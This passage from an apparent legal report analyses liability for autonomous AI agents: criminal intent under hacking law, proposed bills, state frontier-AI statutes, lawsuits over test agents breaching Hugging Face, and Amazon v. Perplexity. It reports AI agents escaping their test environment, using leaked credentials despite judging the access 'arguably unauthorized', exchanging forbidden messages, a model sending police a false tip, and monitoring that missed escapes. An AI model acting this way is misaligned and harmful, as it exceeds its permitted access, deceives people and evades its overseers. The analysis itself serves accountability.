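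The furniture firm would therefore be guilty if a human buyer had used the joinery's password to get its supplies. With an AI agent, there may be no employee whose guilt the court can attribute to the firm. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* gives the example of an AI trading agent that wrongly concludes that spoofing is legal and does it on a large scale. Spoofing means placing orders that a trader intends to cancel, in order to mislead the market about demand, and it is a felony with a maximum of ten years in prison. The people around the agent were at worst negligent in failing to catch the error, which is not enough to convict them. According to the article, constitutional concerns about due process would probably also prevent vicarious liability.

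Prosecutors sometimes combine what different employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by using several checks at once, and the bank did not file the legally required reports. An appeals court let the jury treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of its employees' knowledge. Suppose one engineer at the purchasing agent's developer knows that the agent tries any password it finds, and a colleague knows that customers keep other companies' passwords in shared files. If their knowledge is combined, the developer knows the danger. But combining their knowledge does not show that the developer intended a break-in, because neither engineer wanted the agent to enter anybody's account.

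European law has a similar gap. The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems covers intentional hacking. It also requires member states to make companies liable when poor supervision allowed an offense, but only if a person under the company's authority committed it. Britain's Computer Misuse Act dates from 1990, and Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause serious cyber harm should be an offense.

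### Is existing law enough?

Gabriel Weil worries that nobody may be liable when an agent breaks the law. But Treasury Secretary Bessent and David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, argue that existing liability laws work better than new rules, Stanciuc reports.

The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of law. Bessent's argument is about civil suits. Weil is right about criminal law when nobody knew what the agent would do, and may well be right when people knew only that it might do what it did. In civil law, his warning applies only to harm that occurs even when everyone takes reasonable care and to financial losses that negligence law does not cover.

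Relying on civil suits also assumes that damages will be large enough to change a company's behavior. That is plausible if an agent shuts down a hospital. But if the agent only reads the hospital's records, patients may have trouble proving they lost money, which is partly why unauthorized access is a crime.

The White House has put some informal pressure on AI companies. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that on September 29, 2026, AI executives signed safety commitments that President Trump called "morally binding." In October, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to police during testing, the administration's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm. It warned that it would not tolerate delay, but the warning does not create an offense that prosecutors can charge.

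### The Hawley-Murphy bill

The day after the executives signed, Republican Senator Josh Hawley chaired a subcommittee hearing on attacks by AI agents. He compared agents to other products and said anyone who makes one recklessly should answer for the damage. Most of his Republican colleagues were more worried about falling behind China, while Democrats wanted mandatory safety standards. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to attend.

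Ohm told the senators that hacking law was written for human perpetrators and that the need to prove intent could limit it. He had more faith in state tort law and in consumer protection. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm also suggested letting consumers sue developers and deployers under the CFAA for agents' cyberattacks, and making both strictly liable for serious injuries and deaths.

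On October 1 Hawley and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the CFAA. Operators would face criminal and civil liability for deploying an agent recklessly. Developers would face the same liability if they knew or should have known that their agent was capable of hacking but did not build in reasonable safeguards against it, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). The federal and state attorneys general could bring cases. Murphy said executives might go to jail.

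The bill would make the biggest difference where people ignored warnings. A manager who kept using an agent after it had misused a login would no longer escape liability just because she had not intended the second break-in. The developer's position would change even more, because "should have known" is a negligence standard. A criminal court might have to decide whether it was unreasonable to leave out the $600,000 password check from the previous section. A manager who took every sensible precaution would still be innocent.

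Negligence is an unusual basis for a federal crime, but the Clean Water Act punishes negligent pollution. In 1999 an appeals court upheld a six-month prison sentence for a railroad supervisor in Alaska after a worker's backhoe broke an unprotected oil pipeline beside a river. The argument for treating AI developers the same way is that they, like the supervisor, control a hazard that strangers cannot see. But nobody has yet settled what reasonable safeguards for an agent are, and people should be able to tell in advance what could send them to prison. Leonard Bailey, who used to lead the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, would not bring a CFAA charge over these breaches today. He told Johnson that amending the statute might not help, since laws of this kind are supposed to be neutral between technologies.

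The bill is not law. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, says it was introduced, but the senators' press releases, which Targeted News Service republished, used only the word "announced." Its sponsors, like those of the AI LEAD Act, will have to start again if it does not pass by January. Any new offense would apply only to later conduct, because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws. Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, reported that nobody had filed criminal charges over the OpenAI breaches by October 13.

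### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive or unfair business practices without proving intent. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. The agency has an investigation under way, and its chairman has refused to treat AI agents as independent actors. If the FTC keeps to that position, a company will not be able to defend itself by blaming its agent.

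Deception is probably the easier charge. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* notes that U.S. authorities have already acted against companies for allegedly misrepresenting their cybersecurity safeguards before a breach. If the purchasing agent's developer had advertised that the agent uses only the passwords its customers supply, the FTC could compare that promise with the developer's incident reports, and would not need to show that anyone wanted the agent to break in.

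The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. Instead, it obtains an order, which often lasts twenty years, and can seek more than $50,000 for each violation of that order. A second offense could be far more expensive than the first for a developer with thousands of customers.

### State laws on frontier developers

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that impose duties on companies that develop the most capable models. A company can breach these duties without any employee intending harm. The regulator only has to prove that the company did not publish a document or file a report on time.

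California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and it places the heaviest duties on large developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

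New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the state has already opened registration, according to The Paypers's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The act requires developers with revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026, and it takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Unlike an incident report, an audit may reveal a weakness before an agent exploits it. Congress could still override all three laws, as one of the Senate drafts from September would.

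How much these laws matter for agents depends on what counts as a critical safety incident. The research group LawAI finds it far from clear that the Hugging Face breach was one. Under California's definition, an agent could break into a hundred companies without causing a critical safety incident. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, unless it happens in an evaluation designed to provoke such behavior. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

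California's SB 53 usefully avoids the problem of intent by describing an agent's crime without deciding whether the agent has a mind. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a model that, without meaningful human oversight, does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human." Legislators used this wording only to define what developers must plan for and report, not to punish anyone for the act.

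The fines are small for these companies. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest developer in the top category. The reports may matter more, because they create a dated record of what a company knew. A developer that had reported its agents misusing passwords in March could hardly tell a court in June that the danger was unforeseeable. But none of these laws would require anyone to report the joinery's $9,000 loss, and none applies to the furniture firm, which did not develop a model.

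### What punishment needs

To convict anyone under current hacking law, prosecutors must prove that a human intended the access. The best evidence is likely to be the instructions that person gave, the alerts they read or switched off, and what they did after finding out about the access. Regulators can act without proving a guilty mind, but only against a company that the law covers and that they can find.

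If the furniture firm has dissolved and its agent is still using the joinery's login, nobody has to file a report and there may be nobody to charge. A manager who knew what the agent was doing when she walked away could still be charged, because leaving it running could be evidence of intent. She can go to prison even if she has no money to pay the joinery. A stranger who runs an open-weight model on a rented server can commit the same crimes as anyone else, but will fall below every threshold in the state laws, and the police will have to identify them.

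## What has the law done about the 2026 breach of Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The breach should be one of the easiest cases for holding a company responsible for its agents. OpenAI both trained the model and ran the agents, so it cannot blame a separate operator. It has assets, lawyers and a San Francisco address, and it has published a long account of what its agents did. Yet by early December no court appears to have ruled on the breach. Three lawsuits that rely on it, all in San Francisco Superior Court, are still at an early stage.

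### From the escape to the admission

Most of the known dates come from OpenAI's August 26 technical report. Agents taking a cybersecurity test reached the public internet on July 8 and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face noticed the breach first. On July 16 it announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken in, but it did not know which model was behind the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

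OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On July 19, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged unusual activity inside the company. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account with another company, and on July 20 they asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because it knew an intruder had taken them. Its investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that the two incidents were probably connected, and made the matter public on July 21.

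Eleven days passed between the agents' escape and the alert. An OpenAI team had already seen agents using the internet without permission in late May. On June 27 another alert led staff to the same kind of test, but they advised there was no need to stop it. On July 5 staff found that agents had taken over an internal system, so they shut it down, made repairs, and restarted the tests on July 7. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have led it to respond sooner.

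*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged messages they were not supposed to be able to send, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The three investigators worked for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and spent six days at OpenAI. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could redact non-public information.

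The investigators did not examine how OpenAI detected the breach, so the only account of who noticed what inside the company is OpenAI's. California disputes part of it. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it, whereas OpenAI credits its own alert on July 19 in its report. In both accounts, Hugging Face knew about the break-in before OpenAI did.

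### What OpenAI has admitted

Courts generally let plaintiffs use a company's public statements as evidence against it, so OpenAI's report leaves them with much less to prove about what the agents did. They no longer need an expert to show that the agents were OpenAI's, and proving who was behind the attack is the hardest part of most hacking cases.

OpenAI has admitted facts about the breach without admitting fault. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the breach a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed." The second phrase matters in court because several possible claims depend on what people at the company knew or intended.

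OpenAI also describes many repairs, including its decision on July 25 to stop all work with the main model involved. Under California's rules of evidence, plaintiffs cannot use later repairs to prove that a defendant was careless, since companies might otherwise hesitate to fix things. Plaintiffs may still use them for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible. The German court in the *Aesthetify* chatbot case was freer to draw conclusions from that company's new filter.

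### The suit by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, sued OpenAI's operating company and foundation on September 29. The suit appears to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems, according to a CNBC report cited in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026).

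LASST relies on California's hacking law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer "or causes [it] to be accessed." The last phrase suits AI agents well because it doesn't require anyone at OpenAI to have typed a command. The "knowingly" requirement is harder to meet. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports LASST's allegation that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness."

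The warnings in May and June help LASST, as does OpenAI's decision to run the tests without its usual safeguards against hacking. OpenAI can reply that its staff shut down the compromised system and fixed the weaknesses they knew about before starting again, which looks more like an inadequate repair than a deliberate effort to avoid knowing. OpenAI also reports that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not understand the significance of what the other team had seen in May. A court could combine what the two groups knew, as the appeals court did in *Bank of New England*, but it would still have to find that together they knew a break-in was coming.

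The agents themselves seem to have known quite a lot. OpenAI published a note in which one agent reasoned that attacking Hugging Face with a leaked credential was "arguably unauthorized." No American court has decided whether such reasoning counts as the company's own knowledge, and the same is true of the purchasing agent's note about the varnish price.

LASST also cites section 1714.46, which stops OpenAI from blaming the agents' autonomy but does not prove that anyone at the company knew. The section refers to AI that allegedly caused "a harm to the plaintiff," so OpenAI may point out that its agents broke into Hugging Face's computers, not LASST's.

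LASST also has an argument that does not depend on knowledge. It sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers business practices that are unfair or that break another law. LASST argues that OpenAI unfairly makes everybody else bear the risks of its testing. Courts often judge unfairness by weighing a practice's harm against its benefits, so OpenAI could argue that it must test what its models can do before it can release them safely. LASST would answer that OpenAI could get the same benefits by testing with containment that works.

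The group wants an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something) and its legal fees, but not damages. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the main order the group requests, which would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing" computers without authorization, whether directly or through its agents. Under that wording, another accidental escape might not violate the order, because OpenAI could again say that it did not know. An order requiring specific safeguards, such as continuous monitoring, would be more useful and much easier to enforce.

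OpenAI calls Hugging Face a serious incident but the lawsuit "completely without merit." No later ruling appears to have been reported.

### A nonprofit has to show its own injury

Before a court considers any of this, LASST must have *standing*, the right to bring the claim. For decades, anyone could sue under the Unfair Competition Law on behalf of the public. Some lawyers abused this by demanding settlements from small businesses over minor violations that had hurt none of their clients. In 2004 California's voters changed the law to require that a private plaintiff have suffered an actual injury and lost money or property because of the practice.

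LASST lost no data in the breach. According to Bot Mutiny, LASST claims that its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" from other projects to brief regulators, civil society groups and the public about the incident, and that it has given three such briefings.

The California Supreme Court's decision in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023) supports this argument. A doctors' association had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy on referring patients outside its network, and the court held that this could give the association standing to sue. An organization has standing if it spends resources responding to an unfair practice that threatens a mission it already had, so long as the spending is separate from the cost of suing.

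OpenAI could reply that LASST already explains AI incidents to regulators, so the breach changed the subject of its work without costing it anything. It could also argue that a law group's briefings about an incident are hard to separate from preparing a lawsuit over it. LASST's time records could therefore matter more than anything in OpenAI's technical report, at least at first.

Federal courts are stricter. In 2024 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from doctors' groups that had spent money opposing the abortion drug mifepristone, reasoning that an organization cannot "spend its way into standing." LASST has a better chance in state court, where the federal rule does not apply.

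### Why it matters that Hugging Face has not sued

Hugging Face would not have this problem, because the agents ran code on its servers and downloaded four of its private code repositories, and its staff had to clean up afterward. California's hacking law lets a computer's owner sue for damages and an injunction, and the federal hacking law lets some victims sue. Hugging Face would still have to prove knowledge or intent under those laws. It could also sue for negligence, though the rule against recovering purely financial losses might limit its damages.

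According to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, instead asked OpenAI for $100 million and the full records of what the agents did. OpenAI had not publicly agreed to hand over the records, and The Next Web noted that nothing forced it to. A lawsuit could force it to, because once a case gets past the early motions, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and a judge can punish a refusal.

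Delangue had not sued when that article appeared. A company might avoid such a lawsuit because it could have to reveal its own security weaknesses, and because AI developers may be its customers and partners. Hugging Face still has time to sue, since the California hacking law allows three years from the act or the discovery of the damage, and the federal law allows two.

Nobody else can recover Hugging Face's losses in the meantime. Even if LASST wins everything it has asked for, Hugging Face will receive no money. The joinery in the earlier example would be in the same position if it decided that $9,000 of timber was not worth suing over. Private law depends on the injured party being willing to use it, and victims may be least willing to sue a large developer, even though it may be the company most able to pay.

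### The nonprofits that want to stop new models

On November 12, four nonprofits (Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) filed a *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, is one of the nonprofits' lawyers. The nonprofits ask for far more than LASST does. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that they want a judge to stop all five companies from developing or deploying new AI models.

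They open with the Hugging Face breach and also describe an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, access to an Australian government health database, a false report to Philadelphia police, and the bypassing of a paywall around Georgia's vote counts. They cite reports that the companies were investigating thousands of similar events. But an event under investigation is not a confirmed attack, and the number of events is weak evidence of how many people were harmed.

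Much of the plaintiffs' argument relies on the companies' own warnings. For example, they quote Dario Amodei of Anthropic as saying there is about a 25 percent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly." Such statements make it hard for the companies to call the danger imaginary. But these warnings are predictions, and the plaintiffs still have to show that the companies are doing something unlawful or unfair now.

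Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint calls five practices unlawful, including developing superintelligence and recursive self-improvement (using AI to build better AI). Congress has not banned either one, so the plaintiffs need a judge to find a prohibition in more general laws. Judging by the news stories the complaint cites, the incidents it opens with involve only OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so they are a weak basis for stopping work at Google, Meta and SpaceX.

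The four groups must meet the same standing rule as LASST. A future catastrophe would injure everyone but has not yet cost these groups any money, so they will have to point to something they have already spent or lost. Even a judge who accepted such an expense or loss as grounds to sue might hesitate to halt a whole industry over it. An order against only the developers whose agents have already broken into other people's systems would be easier to justify.

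As of November 13, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled.

### California's suit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. The state's Unfair Competition Law lets him sue on behalf of the public without showing that the state itself was injured, and seek civil penalties that a nonprofit cannot obtain. Fifteen states had already demanded that the company be more open about the breach, as the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced.

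Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in an environment with exploitable flaws, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its precautions. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That would be strong evidence if true, though losing control of an agent does not always mean the agent broke into someone else's computer.

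The claim about misleading the public may be the easiest to prove. California alleges that OpenAI promised secure test environments and robust monitoring while failing to follow its own policies. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state would have to show that these statements were likely to deceive people, but not that anyone intended the agents to hack Hugging Face. OpenAI's defense will probably depend on the exact wording of its statements, because it is harder to show that a company broke a promise of "appropriate safeguards" than a promise that test agents cannot reach the internet.

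California also calls OpenAI's testing a public nuisance, meaning something that unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or property of a whole community. Public nuisance claims were traditionally about problems such as blocked roads and foul smells, but in 2017 a California appeals court applied the law to companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes. The state had to prove that the companies knew lead paint was hazardous, but not that they meant to poison a particular child. If courts take the same approach here, it may be enough for California to prove that OpenAI knew its testing was dangerous, even if OpenAI did not expect an attack on Hugging Face.

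The comparison to lead paint is limited because lead paint was in a great many homes, whereas this attack mainly hurt one company. California responds that any computer connected to the internet could be attacked next. A judge will have to decide whether a risk to the public at large is enough, or whether the harm itself must be widespread.

The state wants OpenAI to change how it works, and Farrell (2026), in *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California*, reports that Bonta also wants financial penalties tied to money OpenAI made from the high-risk parts of its business. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the ordinary civil penalty is up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on what counts as a violation. If each of 80 losses of control were a violation, the maximum would be $200,000. Counting each of the 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack would make it $1.75 million. Neither sum would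 matter much to OpenAI, but if a court counted every Californian who saw a misleading statement, the total could be enormous.

The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that "every major AI lab" has identified. This is a weak legal defense. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a tugboat company argued that few other tugs carried working radios to receive storm warnings. Judge Learned Hand replied that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution. Evidence that other laboratories have the same problem might help California show that OpenAI should have foreseen it.

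California also disputes OpenAI's description of its response as extensive and transparent. The state alleges that the company answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A court can examine what OpenAI handed over, so this may be one of the first disputes to be resolved.

### Late notice in Australia and Philadelphia

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself, but other victims have depended on somebody telling them. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the government did not hear about it until September. OpenAI had already published its long account of the Hugging Face breach on August 26. The prime minister called the direct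 effects of the Medicare breach minor but the incident "completely unacceptable."

A developer may not realize for months what its agent did, or it may know and say nothing. The remedy for the first is better monitoring, while the second may justify a penalty. The victim can't tell which occurred, because only the developer's internal records can show it.

The Philadelphia police had even less chance of working out what had happened. In October, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had sent them a false tip about an unsolved murder. Police receive many false tips, and this one may have had nothing linking it to an AI company. The potential harm also differed from that of a hack, because detectives could have wasted time on the tip or questioned an innocent person. If they had acted on it, each week of delay in telling them it was false would have made the mistake harder to undo.

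The White House Super Intelligence Force's warning about late reporting is not legally binding by itself, and existing notification laws do not require an intruder to report a breach. American states instead require the company that held stolen personal data to tell the people affected. Legislators had no reason to expect that an intruder would be a large company willing to identify itself.

The state laws on frontier developers do not fully solve this either. California's 15-day deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, so a developer that monitors its agents badly gets more time to report. The developer also reports to the state, not the victim. A better rule would require developers to tell the affected organization and would penalize them for failing to keep the records needed to discover incidents. It should cover small incidents too, since a developer may not be able to judge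 how much damage a false tip or a copied file will do.

The risk of lawsuits is an argument against relying on voluntary reports, even though it can reasonably be raised against strict reporting duties. OpenAI invited outside investigators in and published far more than the law clearly required, and plaintiffs are now using both reports against it. Wijk and colleagues write that they were conscious of the risk of discouraging other developers from doing the same, and that this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction. If candor mainly leads to lawsuits, the next company may publish much less. A company that must disclose an incident gains much less from secrecy, and legislators could reduce its penalty if it reports quickly.

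### A known, solvent developer that admits the facts

OpenAI meets all four conditions for a responsible principal, including being able to stop its agents. It began shutting down the tests soon after the July 19 alert, without waiting for a court order. But before then, being able to stop the agents did not help Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not realize what they were doing. A principal also needs to know when its agent has caused trouble, a requirement that is easy to overlook when the principal is an office manager who checks orders every Monday.

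OpenAI was identified as the responsible company within four days of Hugging Face's announcement, but making it pay could take years. OpenAI's admissions don't settle the remaining disputes, which are about whether LASST's lost hours count as an injury, what OpenAI's staff knew, and which safeguards a judge can order. The clearest way to get compensation would be for Hugging Face to sue or reach a settlement. California has the best chance of changing how OpenAI tests its models, because it has standing and can ask for specific safeguards.

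The result would probably have been much worse if OpenAI had been unable or unwilling to identify itself. Hugging Face had logs of the attack and the name of a server, but the agents had logged in with its own users' credentials, which anyone could find on the internet. An investigator who followed only the account names would have reached people who had nothing to do with the attack.

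## Can a website keep agents out through its terms of service?

Most agents log in to websites with an account that a customer gave them, as the furniture firm's purchasing agent does every week on the wholesaler's site. If the wholesaler doesn't want to deal with agents, it can forbid them in its terms of service, the contract between a site and the people who use it.

### How terms of service bind a user

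Courts enforce terms of service against people who had clear notice of them and did something that showed agreement, even though almost nobody reads them. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, enforced Amazon's terms against a shopper who wanted to sue over its prices. According to DWW's summary, Amazon had told him in notices near the buttons on the registration and checkout pages that clicking meant accepting the linked terms.

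A link at the bottom of a page is usually not enough to bind visitors to a website's terms. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), a federal appeals court refused to enforce a bookseller's terms against a customer who had no reason to notice the link. But visitors who know the terms and keep coming back may be bound without clicking anything. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), a company's software robot queried a website every day and received the site's terms only after each query. A federal appeals court in New York held the company to the terms because it knew them by then.

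European law also lets sites restrict automated visitors by contract. In 2015 the EU's highest court ruled that EU database law did not stop Ryanair from using its website terms to forbid a price-comparison company from copying its flight data.

### When an agent clicks "agree"

If the office manager opened the firm's account with the wholesaler and accepted the terms herself, those terms bind the firm whether she or the agent places later orders. Under Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025), for example, account holders accept responsibility for "all activities that occur under your account or password."

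The answer is less certain if the agent opens the account. Suppose it finds cheaper varnish at a new supplier, registers in the firm's name and ticks the box to accept its terms. Under UETA, a contract can form even if nobody at the firm saw the page. An instruction to keep the workshop stocked probably authorizes the agent to accept ordinary terms, since it could hardly shop online otherwise, but probably not an unusual term, such as a $500 fee for every automated order.

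A supplier whose terms ban agents would be in the awkward position of relying on a click that those terms prohibit. It could argue that the firm chose to send an agent and should not benefit from breaking the terms. If the agent registered under an invented name and had no principal, the click would bind nobody.

### What a site can do about a breach

A site can block the agent, close the customer's account or sue. Amazon's terms let it refuse service, close accounts and cancel orders "in its sole discretion," so it can do any of these without a court's permission. But a site that closes an account loses a customer, possibly a good one.

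Suing customers for using agents is rarely worthwhile. Contract damages compensate for a loss, and a wholesaler that sells $480 of hinges at full price has not lost anything just because software placed the order.

The wholesaler could, however, recover the $9,000 for the timber from the furniture firm if it refunded the joinery and its terms made customers responsible for whatever their agents do on the site. It would not have to prove that anyone was careless or knew about the order, and the negligence rule against recovering purely financial losses would not apply. But if the terms included a clause like Amazon's on account holders, the wholesaler could try to bill the joinery instead, because the order went through the joinery's account. The joinery would then have to persuade a court that the clause was unfair or did not cover a stranger's use of its password.

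The agent's developer has usually not agreed to the site's terms as a customer would, so the site needs another legal basis for suing the developer. The site could claim that the developer induced customers to break their contracts, but it would have to show that the developer knew about those contracts. A letter demanding that the developer stop is good evidence that it knew.

A website's owner could also sue for trespass to chattels, or wrongful interference with somebody's property. In 2000 eBay used this claim to stop a company whose program searched its auctions up to 100,000 times a day. But since *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California has required proof that the interference harmed the computers or how they worked. A shopping agent that loads twenty pages to buy some screws doesn't cause either kind of harm.

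### What Amazon and eBay tell agents to do

Amazon added detailed rules on agents to its terms well before it sued anyone over them. The May 30, 2025 version defines an agent as software or a service that takes "autonomous or semi-autonomous action" for a person or organization. An agent must identify itself at all times, including by name in every request it sends. It may not imitate human typing, solve CAPTCHAs, or get around a block. It must also answer truthfully if asked whether it is a computer, and stay away if Amazon has asked it to. ConductAtlas' *Amazon Conditions of Use*, which tracks changes to the terms, shows that the identification rule was still in place on September 14, 2026.

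eBay starts from a ban. Its user agreement already prohibited robots without its express permission, and Value Added Resource's *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents* reports that it has since added "buy-for-me agents" and "any end-to-end flow that attempts to place orders without human review." Having a person approve each purchase would not necessarily satisfy eBay, because these are only examples of the automated tools it prohibits. CX Network quotes the company's explanation that the rules keep interactions "predictable and safe."

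Both companies also put instructions in robots.txt, a file that tells automated visitors which pages to avoid. Amazon used its file to turn away two of OpenAI's bots, but EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* notes that the file is not legally binding and bots can ignore it.

### When access is "without authorization"

Hacking law appeals to website owners because it applies even to people who never agreed to a site's terms. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets the owner of a computer sue someone who accesses it without authorization, though the owner must usually have lost at least $5,000 within a year.

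The Supreme Court narrowed the hacking law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant in Georgia had taken money to look up a license plate in a police database. The Court held that he did not break the law because he was entitled to use the database, even though he used it for a bad reason. It compared access to a gate that is either up or down. It also warned that a broader reading could make criminals of people who break a website's terms by embellishing a dating profile. But the Court did not decide whether only a technical barrier, such as a password, can close the gate, or whether a contract can too.

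In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit applied this to a company that copied public LinkedIn profiles. The court thought a page anyone could view probably had no gate to close, even after LinkedIn told hiQ to stop. On LinkedIn's contract claim, however, a trial judge later found that hiQ had broken the user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment.

Neither case decides what happens when a customer lets someone else use a password-protected account. The Ninth Circuit had considered that question in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), where a company had Facebook users' permission to use their accounts and continued after Facebook told it to stop. The court held that the users' permission was no longer enough once Facebook had objected.

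### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes Comet, a web browser with a built-in AI assistant that can shop. According to the court opinion quoted in *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026), the assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site.

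SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Amazon asked Perplexity to stop using shopping agents about a year before suing it. Perplexity agreed, but started again when it released Comet. On November 4, 2025, Amazon sued under the federal hacking law and its California counterpart, alleging that Comet hid that software was doing the shopping.

Amazon argued that an agent needed the site's permission as well as the customer's. It called Perplexity's Comet "a textbook violation," according to *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot* (Konnath, 2026). Perplexity argued that its agent had the same permissions as the user who sent it, and that only the users accessed Amazon. It also claimed that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" shoppers with advertising, according to *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026).

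In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. She found strong evidence that Perplexity's Comet browser entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon," as Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* reports. The order barred Perplexity's agents from the password-protected parts of Amazon's site and required the company to destroy data it had collected there. The Ninth Circuit put the order on hold on March 17, before it took effect.

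At a hearing in June, as the appeal judges looked for the right comparison, Judge Eric Tung suggested that perhaps "the user is giving the key to Perplexity," which then enters Amazon's computers itself, according to a report on Stockopedia. On that view, Amazon would probably have won.

On August 4 the court sided with Perplexity and canceled the injunction. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court's conclusion that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes." The judges therefore treated the user, working through their own computer, as the person who accessed Amazon, and said this made the case different from *Power Ventures*. They reached the same result under California's law. Because Amazon's reading could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution, they also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts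 resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor.

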